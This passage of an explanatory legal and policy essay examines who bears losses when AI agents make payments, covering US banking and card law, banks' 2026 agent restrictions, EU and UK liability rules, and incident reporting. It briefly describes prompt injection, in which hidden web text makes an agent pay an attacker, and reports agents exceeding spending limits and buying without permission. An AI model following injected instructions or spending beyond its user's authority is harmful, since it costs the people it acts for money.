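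Regulators wrote this exception with people in mind. If you lend your brother your card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, you bear the whole loss under the official commentary on the rule, because he exceeded the authority you gave him. The case looks much the same when an agent spends $4,000 after its user set a limit of $400.

A customer probably wouldn't gain by objecting that software isn't a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, the customer started the transfer, just as they would with a banking app. If the company behind the agent is the person who acted, the customer gave that company the login. But Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an agent counts as someone the customer has authorized.

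Here is who would probably bear the loss in five situations, if the customer has a personal account and reports the problem in time.

| What happened | Paid by bank transfer | Paid by credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid a fake shop and nothing arrived | Customer | Card issuer or shop |
| The agent ordered the wrong camera and it arrived | Customer, unless the shop accepts a return | Customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
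| Text hidden on a web page made the agent pay an attacker | Unsettled | Unsettled, unless the charge was for goods that never arrived |
| A thief stole the login or card number from the agent's vendor | Bank, above the legal limit | Card issuer or shop, above $50 |
| The agent kept paying after the customer told the bank to stop it | Bank | Probably the card issuer |

Prompt injection is the hardest case because it falls between two kinds of fraud that the law treats in opposite ways. Regulation E provides no refund when a fraudster talks a customer into sending money, because the customer sent it. But if the fraudster tricks the customer into revealing a password and then sends the money himself, the transfer is unauthorized. In a prompt injection, the attacker never has the password but writes the instruction that the agent follows. The bank can argue that the agent made the payment using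 access the customer had given it, while the customer can argue that the attacker made the payment, using the agent much as a thief uses a stolen card. The customer's argument seems stronger if the hidden text triggers a payment unrelated to the customer's request than if it makes a bad shop look good to the agent.

The case is simpler when a thief steals the login, because the customer gave it to the vendor, not to the thief. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained access by robbery or fraud. The law also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

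Small firms have much less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. For business accounts and most wire transfers, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat the payment as authorized. Citi (2026) warns in its online banking agreement that a transfer may be final even if the account number doesn't belong to the named recipient. The payee's name therefore has to be checked against the shop's before the agent pays.

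### Credit cards and mistaken orders

A customer who gives an agent a credit card number has probably authorized its purchases too. Under US credit card law, apparent authority is enough, meaning that the agent reasonably seemed to be acting for the cardholder. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived no matter who placed the order, so the camera buyer could have recovered the $400 this way. That wouldn't work if the agent had chosen the wrong camera and the shop had delivered it as ordered.

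The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act might seem to cover that kind of mistake. Every state except New York has adopted this 1999 model law. It makes a contract binding even if two computer programs agreed to it and no human reviewed it. It calls such a program an "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include a shop's checkout page.

The Act lets an individual cancel an order they made by mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Suppose a person types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. They can cancel the order if they promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

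But the rule protects a person who makes a mistake while using another party's machine, and when an AI agent orders the wrong thing, the customer's own machine has made the mistake. Under the official comments on the Act, an electronic agent is a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let such programs act autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Even if a court extended the rule to an agent's errors, a shop could defeat most claims by showing that its checkout gave the agent a chance to correct the order. The rule also doesn't help a customer recover money from a fake shop that has disappeared.

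### What banks did in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, which added to banks' worries about agents that manage money. By October 19, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had announced that outside agents couldn't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still allowed approved services to read account balances.

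Their reasons differed slightly. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan was worried about thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and planned to keep its restriction until it had worked out who was liable for payments an AI authorized.

The restrictions didn't keep every agent out. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed an Axios report that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords. The banks also changed their contracts to cover the agents that got in.

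JPMorgan acted first, on October 27. According to Colliander, its new terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and customers who let an outside AI in anyway are responsible for all the risks and losses. Bank of America warned its customers the same day not to share their logins with agents. In November, PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

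Citi added a section on AI agents to its agreement in November. Under it, Citi treats whatever an outside agent does as "authorized by You", even if the agent misreads its instructions or exceeds its authority. If someone else gets the login through the agent, Citi treats that person's transactions as authorized too. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether the actions were valid. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

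Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on November 24, an AI tool's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The agreement itself is firmer. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), it deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you", and the bank doesn't screen them, even for manipulation such as prompt injection. Customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Until they notify the bank, they remain responsible for what the agent does.

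Much of this extends older rules about people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* already made customers responsible for transactions by human delegates, including ones the customers "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. A sample clause collected by Law Insider does the same for services that log in to download account data. But Wells Fargo offers tools that limit what some delegates can do. A customer can also sue a delegate who takes the money but can't sue software, and the software's vendor may have limited its own liability.

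### What a contract can't take away

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. A bank therefore can't make an unauthorized transfer authorized by defining it as such in its agreement. Citi, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan all make their terms subject to applicable law.

Citi's clause on leaked logins looks the most doubtful for personal accounts, since a thief who steals a password from an agent's vendor didn't get it from the customer. Citi also can't use its disclaimer to avoid investigating a transfer that a consumer properly reports as unauthorized. A bank that breaks the Act can owe a customer the actual loss plus $100 to $1,000 and reasonable legal fees, which makes it more practical to bring a small claim.

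Wells Fargo's rule on withdrawing access mostly follows Regulation E, but the bank demands more evidence than the regulation does. Colliander cites Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, who asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway. Under Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the customer told the bank. If they did, later transfers should count as unauthorized. If they told only the agent or its vendor, the customer probably bears the loss. The safest course is to notify the bank in writing and change the password.

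Even a clause that a court would reject can save a bank money if customers believe it and don't complain. Wells Fargo's May agreement also sends most disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and bars customers from joining a class action. A customer can win in arbitration without creating a precedent that others can use. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, by contrast, ended in a public ruling.

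### What regulators have said

By early December, regulators were examining how banks' new terms assign liability for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Most of the largest US banks have national charters, which limit a state's power to inspect them, though a state can still sue to enforce laws that apply to them.

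Federal officials had been more sympathetic to the banks in October. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, but that officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize an agent and who is liable when it fails. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. In an exchange published by Rep. Foster's office, a questioner asked whether Congress should address what happens when an agent does something unauthorized with a payment.

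Courts may settle some of these questions before regulators do. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Ward, a speaker quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, predicted that new regulation would come through "a new set of accidents". If so, early adopters will bear the losses from those accidents too.

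### Who could have stopped the payment?

Banks have a reasonable case for refusing to pay. They didn't build the agent, choose it or write its instructions. When an agent logs in with the right password and sends $400, the bank can't see that the user wanted a camera from a well-known retailer. A Wells Fargo spokesperson pointed out that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank doesn't always know when they do. If banks repaid every mistake, they would be insuring other companies' products, including carelessly made ones.

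The customer often can't control the agent either. The new terms make customers responsible for monitoring it, but people use agents to avoid watching every step, and an agent's messages may never show its uncertainty about a payment. The vendor has more control, but the bank usually has a contract only with the customer.

Banks do have some defences, though. Zeltser argues that threats, losses and legal action have pushed them to secure customers' devices in four waves. They now recognise individual browsers, protect their mobile apps, analyse how people type and tie logins to particular devices. Schwab evidently recognised Muse often enough to block it dozens of times a week. A bank that can detect an agent could also hold the agent's first payment to a new recipient until the customer approves it on a phone.

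Digital Transactions (2026) compares the problem to earlier disputes over Zelle, a US payment service through which fraudsters tricked people into sending money. Banks that handled such fraud well learned to judge a payment against the customer's usual behaviour. They now also have to determine whether they are dealing with the customer or the customer's agent.

An undated version of JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* would make that easier by requiring agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether they are human. But if a bank turns away every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to make their agents look like people.

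The terms could also leave banks knowing less about agent failures. A bank that treats every agent transaction as authorized has less reason to find out why one went wrong, and customers who expect the bank to refuse their claim may not report the loss. British banks became less aware of cash machine fraud in much the same way. Modern banks have far better fraud records, but those records won't show that an agent was involved unless somebody checks.

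### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%, according to a report by Apollo's chief economist that Albu describes. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

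Moving $5,000 from a typical checking account to one that pays 3.3% would earn a customer an extra $160 a year. Letting an agent do this would be worthwhile unless it had more than about a 3% chance each year of losing the whole amount. Nobody has good figures for that risk, and someone who can't afford to lose $5,000 might reasonably refuse even at 1%. But a block that protects customers from that loss also denies them the extra interest.

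The two motives are hard to separate because the same block serves both. One test would be whether banks let agents make relatively safe transfers. An agent that can move money only between verified accounts in the customer's own name can't pay a fake camera shop, though it could still move the customer's savings to another bank. If a bank blocked those transfers too, while its own assistant could make similar ones, customer safety would be a less convincing explanation.

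JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS. This could also have an innocent explanation, since a bank can test its own assistant, limit what it does and keep its activity log, none of which it can easily do with Muse. Both motives are probably real. Because large sums are at stake, regulators have good reason to ask for evidence of the harm that the restrictions prevent.

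### What agent vendors and card networks promise

Customers who can't recover a loss from their bank may try the agent's vendor, but vendors' terms tend to be no more generous. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $400 lost on the camera, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable. The US terms also required most disputes to go to arbitration and barred class actions, though new users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw usually have licences that disclaim all liability.

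Customers who use agentic accounts on the brokerage app Robinhood accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", American Banker reports. But the agent's money sits in a separate account, and customers can set firm spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Somebody who puts $500 in that account risks much less than somebody who gives an agent the password to their savings.

Card networks are trying to limit agents in a similar way. Visa and Mastercard announced agent payment programmes in April 2025. These replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular agent and to limits the customer has approved. A thief can do less with a stolen token than with a card number, and the network has a record of what the customer allowed. The agent doesn't need the customer's bank login, and the customer keeps the usual right to dispute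 a card payment.

American Express has gone further by promising Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases made by agents. Its programme lets agents pay with American Express cards and checks that a purchase reflects what the customer wanted, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The protection will be most valuable if it covers an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest shop, since cardholders can already dispute goods that never arrive. American Express issues cards and runs its own network, so if it pays for these mistakes, it can also change the rules for the agents that keep making them.

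## Which liability rules would compensate users and make firms learn?

Making a company like American Express pay for an agent's mistakes fits an idea from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should make whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply pay for it, because that party will then prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

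In the camera case, the vendor could probably prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers, because it could build one check on payees and run it for every customer. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) also says that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can.

Users can guard against some losses themselves. They can back up files for a few dollars a month, or keep savings in an account the agent can't reach. A good rule would make vendors pay for most failures but leave users some reason to take these precautions.

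### Who would install a $2 safeguard?

Suppose an agent has 100,000 users, each with a 1% chance of losing $500 this year. The vendor could prevent those losses with a safeguard that costs $2 per user. The safeguard is worth having because the vendor would spend $200,000 to prevent about 1,000 losses totaling $500,000.

If nobody can hold the vendor liable, it saves $2 per user by leaving the safeguard out. It might still install the safeguard if customers understood the risk and would pay $2 more for protection. But a customer who thinks the risk is one in 1,000 would value that protection at only 50 cents.

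To decide whether a vendor was negligent, a court can use a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a safeguard costs $2 per user and would prevent $5 of expected harm, a vendor that omits it fails the test and owes each user $5 on average, so the vendor installs it. The vendor also installs it under strict liability, because it would owe the $5 whether or not it was careless.

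Negligence and strict liability differ when the vendor can't yet prevent the harm. Suppose 100,000 users also face a 0.2% chance of losing $500 through a failure nobody yet knows how to prevent. Under negligence, about 200 users lose a total of $100,000 and the vendor owes them nothing. Under strict liability, the vendor repays them, so it has a reason to look for a fix.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that under a negligence rule, a careful firm doesn't have to pay for the harm it still causes, so it sells too much of a risky product. In this example, the agent would be $1 too cheap. Strict liability adds that dollar to the price, but it can make users less careful. Courts can correct for this by awarding careless users less. Shavell also found that liability matters most when customers misjudge the risk, since well-informed customers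 would avoid unsafe products or demand a discount.

### When most victims never claim

Under either rule, the vendor installs the safeguard only if it expects enough victims to claim successfully. It expects to pay $5 per user if all victims do, but less than the safeguard's $2 cost if fewer than 40% do.

Xiao and colleagues found compensation in about 6% of publicised AI incidents. Few of those incidents involved agents, but the figure can illustrate the effect of a low success rate for claims. If 6% of victims in this example won compensation, the vendor would expect to pay only 30 cents per user. It would save $200,000 by omitting the safeguard, pay 60 victims a total of $30,000, and leave the other 940 with losses of $470,000.

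Those 940 people may be acting sensibly. If a $500 claim has an even chance of success and takes $300 worth of time, it isn't worth making. The vendor's terms can make things worse by capping what each victim can recover. With a cap of $240, like the one for OpenAI's $20-a-month customers in 2025, five in six victims would have to claim successfully before the safeguard paid for itself.

A vendor with little money has a weak incentive to include the safeguard, even if every harmed user files a claim. If paying out $100,000 would bankrupt it, it risks only $1 per user by leaving the safeguard out.

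Courts could in principle restore the incentive by multiplying damages. With a 6% success rate, they would have to award about $8,300 for each $500 loss. That would persuade a solvent vendor to install the safeguard, but victims who didn't claim would still get nothing.

### Five ways to handle the loss

| Approach | Who gets paid | How fast | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Users who can prove carelessness | Months or years | Which known precautions it should have taken |
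| Strict product liability | Users harmed by a defect, if the law covers their kind of loss | Months or years | The cost of each successful claim, even if it took care |
| Reimbursement rule | Users whose payment fits the definition | Usually days | Patterns in payments, but not why the agent made them |
| No-fault fund | Anyone with a covered loss | Weeks to years, depending on the proof required | Which failures recur, though vendors may not feel their cost |
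| Immunity in return for safeguards | Often nobody | Not applicable | What auditors find before harm occurs |

A system can combine these. For example, a bank could repay a customer within days and then make a negligent vendor cover the cost. The bank could also pursue 1,000 losses, each too small to justify its own claim, in a single $500,000 claim that would be worth bringing.

### What would an American user have to prove?

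In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission from the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, whose money it used. Fowler had logged it into a grocery account that held his payment details. OpenAI's safeguard, which should have made Operator ask before buying anything, did not work.

A user who sued over such a purchase would normally have to show that a firm's carelessness caused the loss. Haykel points out that courts have no settled standard of care for agents, and that the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the user may all have contributed to a failure. US courts also generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, so a negligence claim over eggs or a camera might fail before anyone examined the agent.

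The result can also depend on where the user lives. Suppose a court finds a user half responsible for a $400 loss. In 35 states, the user could still recover $200. In another ten, the user would get nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, bar claims from people who are even 1% at fault. A vendor can therefore gain a lot by arguing that the user shouldn't have given the agent a password.

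Haykel suggests shifting some of the burden of proof from users to developers. If a user showed that an agent's departure from industry best practice had caused the loss, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer would then have to show that it met the applicable standards or, if there were none, used reasonable safeguards.

California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, its law AB 316 has stopped companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Users still have to prove their case, and companies can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that the user was partly to blame.

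One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would count financial injury as harm, which could help the camera buyer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when licensed professionals use them, as long as the developers publish detailed documentation and don't act recklessly. Under that bill, a small accounting firm that adopted an agent early would bear more of the risk. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

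### What the EU's new rules leave out

The EU has chosen strict liability for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An agent launched before that date can also be covered if an update changes it substantially. The directive covers AI systems whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a warning alone can't make an unsafe product safe.

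But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, and it leaves out most of the losses that early users of agents have reported.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes personal emails that the user can restore for free | Usually not, because there may be no material loss |
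| Deletes a company's live database | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Sends €400 to a fake camera shop | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks private messages | No, though data protection law may apply |

Free, open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, so a user of an agent like OpenClaw might have no manufacturer to claim from. A company that builds that software into a product it sells can be liable.

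Victims who qualify get help with evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, in a form the court can understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, so a user doesn't have to explain how a language model works.

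A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence is a particular problem for early adopters because the first victims of a new kind of failure may get nothing, while later victims can rely on what the first failures revealed. Finland excludes the defence, but Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

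Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at earlier stages and five with no visible progress. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a firm's fault had led to what its AI did. It could have helped people claim for financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it didn't expect agreement. A European whose AI agent pays a fake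 shop must therefore rely mainly on contract law, national negligence law and payment rules.

### Britain's test of automatic repayment

Britain has the closest large-scale test of a reimbursement rule. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to repay victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which fraudsters trick people into sending money. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

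The sending firm must normally repay the customer within five business days, and the receiving firm covers half the cost. Previously, receiving firms generally paid nothing, though they were well placed to spot accounts collecting money from scam victims.

*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Frontier Economics wrote for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers the rule's first year. Firms repaid 65% of the money lost, up from 54% before. The increase was modest partly because most large banks had already joined a voluntary repayment scheme. The share repaid ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, although some of that gap came from differences in how firms recorded claims.

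The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88%, for the first 18 months, but this covers only claims that qualify under the rule. The evaluation's 65% also includes losses outside the rule, such as payments to crypto exchanges. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days, whereas Jake Moffatt waited about 15 months for his refund from Air Canada.

### Did banks prevent more fraud once they had to pay?

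Frontier Economics estimated that losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The five firms that had been receiving the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The largest cut among the five that had received the least was 23%. Firms also told the researchers that the rule had led them to hold more payments and watch incoming money more closely.

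This pattern suggests that the rule worked, but it isn't conclusive. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 might also have improved without the rule.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported the opposite trend in its *Fraud report 2026 press release* (2026), with losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Much of the conflict comes from how the two sources date losses. If someone paid a fake investment firm in June 2024 and the bank closed the claim in March 2025, Frontier Economics would assign the loss to 2024, before the rule began, while UK Finance would assign it to 2025. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger businesses, which the rule leaves out. But in its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) argued that counting by payment date misses scams that victims take a long time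 to notice.

Newer figures are less encouraging. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. Together with the 2025 total, this implies that losses were almost the same in the second half of 2025, so they seem to have risen during 2025 and then levelled off. The rule hasn't produced a lasting fall in total losses, though they might have been higher without it.

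Some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the rule's annual net benefit at £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs. If the rule caused all of the increase in international losses, and scams not yet reported fell in line with the others, the net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

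### Did repayment make people careless?

There is little sign so far that it did. According to the PSR, firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the rule's first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. In the evaluation, firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they found the customer had invented the scam.

These numbers can't rule out moral hazard. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims for carelessness, even when they thought the customer had been careless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so most had no reason to change their behaviour because of it. Carelessness could increase as more people learn about the rule.

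The rule also leaves customers with some of the risk. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a claim unless the customer is vulnerable. For someone who lost £300 on a camera, £100 would be a third of the loss, which is probably enough to discourage carelessness but a lot for a person on a low income.

### Would the same rule work for agents?

British law would have to specify whether a scam on an agent counts as a scam on its user. Britain's rule on payment scams covers consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment, and it may not apply when a fake shop fools only the agent. The rule also excludes ordinary disputes about goods, so it wouldn't help a user whose agent bought the wrong camera from an honest shop.

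A larger problem is that the bank pays although another company may be better able to prevent the loss. Business Quarter reports that 58% of British cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms, but the platforms don't have to contribute to refunds. UK Finance wants them to verify sellers and help pay for fraud prevention. The banks have an interest in sharing the bill, but their argument fits Calabresi's principle, since a platform can remove a fake shop's advert before anyone reaches the shop.

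With agents, the bank could pay $5 per user while the vendor saved $2 by omitting the safeguard. Letting the bank recover its money from the vendor would fix this without making the customer wait. The bank would also need enough of the activity log to show what went wrong. The PSR planned to begin a formal consultation on its rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

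### Funds that pay without finding fault

A no-fault fund would pay anyone with a covered loss. The US vaccine injury programme works roughly this way and has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. Claimants don't have to show that a manufacturer was careless, but many claims have still taken years because it can be hard to tell whether a vaccine caused an illness. A fund for AI agents would also have to check whether the agent made a mistake or the user regretted a purchase.

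The fund's effect on safety would depend on how vendors paid for it. If every vendor contributed $5 per user regardless of its record, the vendor in the example would still save $2 by omitting its safeguard. If contributions depended on the claims against each vendor, it would install the safeguard. But insurers have little data on agent failures, so a new fund would struggle to set fair contributions. If joining was voluntary, the safest vendors might also stay out to avoid paying for other vendors' mistakes.

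Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorized payments by financial agents. He also describes the US fund for oil spills, which can pay victims when the responsible company won't and then try to recover the money from it. A fund like this for agents could repay the camera buyer quickly, collect evidence from many similar claims, and charge the vendor if the vendor had left out a reasonable safeguard.

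### Protection in return for safeguards

Lawmakers could instead offer vendors a safe harbour, meaning legal protection in return for meeting a standard. California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers after an audit. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage.

This has one advantage over liability. If certification required the $2 safeguard, a vendor that wanted the protection would install it even if no victim sued. But the 200 users who suffered losses nobody could prevent would get nothing, and the vendor would have less reason to look for a fix. The certifiers would also compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to be lenient. And a safeguard that passed an audit might be useless against agents released a year later.

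A narrower version would stop customers from suing but still let outsiders sue. Haykel presents this as a way to respect contracts while protecting bystanders. It would protect early adopters poorly because they are customers and so couldn't sue. Haykel also suggests requiring certified vendors to join a no-fault fund, which would protect early adopters much better.

### Does liability slow innovation?

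Vendors can reasonably object that liability might keep useful products off the market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found evidence for and against this in medicine.

Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) studied US states that limited damages in medical malpractice cases and found that patents for medical devices fell by about 14%. If liability held back innovation, patents should have risen. A likely reason for the fall is that doctors who faced less liability had less need for devices that made treatment safer. In a later study, Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers developed more safety technology after news reports in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. That change came from public fear as well as any legal threat, but it shows that a visible failure can create demand for safer products.

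Their study of medical implants supports the vendors' objection. Around 1990, jaw implants from Vitek, a small company, failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material worth a few cents per implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. New implant patents fell by about 36% compared with patents for other medical devices, even though most of the affected companies had nothing to do with the jaw implants. In 1998, Congress gave material suppliers more protection from such lawsuits.

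The study suggests a danger for AI agents. If a small agent vendor goes bankrupt, its customers may sue the company that supplied the language model, and that company might then refuse to supply small vendors, including careful ones. The evidence is indirect, because software differs from surgical implants and patents measure new ideas, not how many people a product helps or harms.

Exempting model developers altogether would go too far, because the model often makes the decision that causes the loss. The EU directive allows claims against both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component. But the component maker can escape liability by proving that the fault came from the product's design or from instructions it received from the product's maker. A model developer could therefore be liable if its model missed obvious signs of a scam, but not if the vendor had told the model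 to skip its safety checks.

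## What do regulators learn, and would incident sharing spread it?

To choose between liability rules, lawmakers need to know how often AI agents cost people money, and how much. Regulators know very little about either. They can learn of a failure through complaints, lawsuits, press stories or mandatory company reports, but all four work best for large or unusual losses.

### How 1,000 small losses can go unnoticed

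Suppose a network of fake camera shops fools the AI agents of 1,000 people, who lose $400 each. If one firm had lost the $400,000, it would probably have called the police and its lawyers. Most of the 1,000 victims won't report the loss to any official. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found in 2021 that fewer than 5% of consumer fraud victims had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that handles complaints about businesses.

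At that rate, the 1,000 losses would produce about 50 complaints. If the fraudsters used 25 shop names, each shop would draw about two complaints, some to the FTC and others to state attorneys general. Most would describe a missing camera and wouldn't mention an agent, because the buyers don't know why their agents paid. The FTC looks for patterns in complaints but doesn't resolve individual ones, so the buyers have little reason to add detail.

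A lawsuit produces better evidence because each side has to present its case. But hardly anyone sues over $400, and many banks and vendors send disputes to private arbitration. Reporters prefer failures that make good stories, such as the one that sent an AI safety researcher running to her computer to save her inbox.

Banks also have to report suspected crimes to the US Treasury, though generally only when at least $5,000 is involved. Payments into one fraudster's account could add up to that amount, but the bank's report would describe the account and probably not the software that sent the payments. The bank isn't allowed to tell the victims that it filed a report.

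### What AI developers must report

Several newer laws make AI companies report serious failures directly. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The American laws cover companies that train the largest models.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | A national authority or the EU's AI Office |
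| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Catastrophic harm, injuries after a model escapes control or a thief takes it, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The largest of these developers | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

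California exempts the reports from its public records law. The emergency office can pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting in 2027, it must write an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

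### Has the EU's duty started?

Officially, Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. In practice it may cover very few systems until December 2027.

The confusion comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. EU lawmakers postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the Omnibus's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal site. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June.

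The new timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73, which requires companies to report incidents involving those systems. The postponed provisions start to apply on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty therefore covers a category of system whose legal definition isn't yet fully in force.

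Specialists have differed on when the duty to report incidents takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as already in force for AI in many regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when negotiators had only a provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that would take effect later. The final text supports the earlier date for the article itself, but a company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until its system legally becomes high-risk. Systems that companies launch before the deadline also stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

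### Would a $400 loss ever count?

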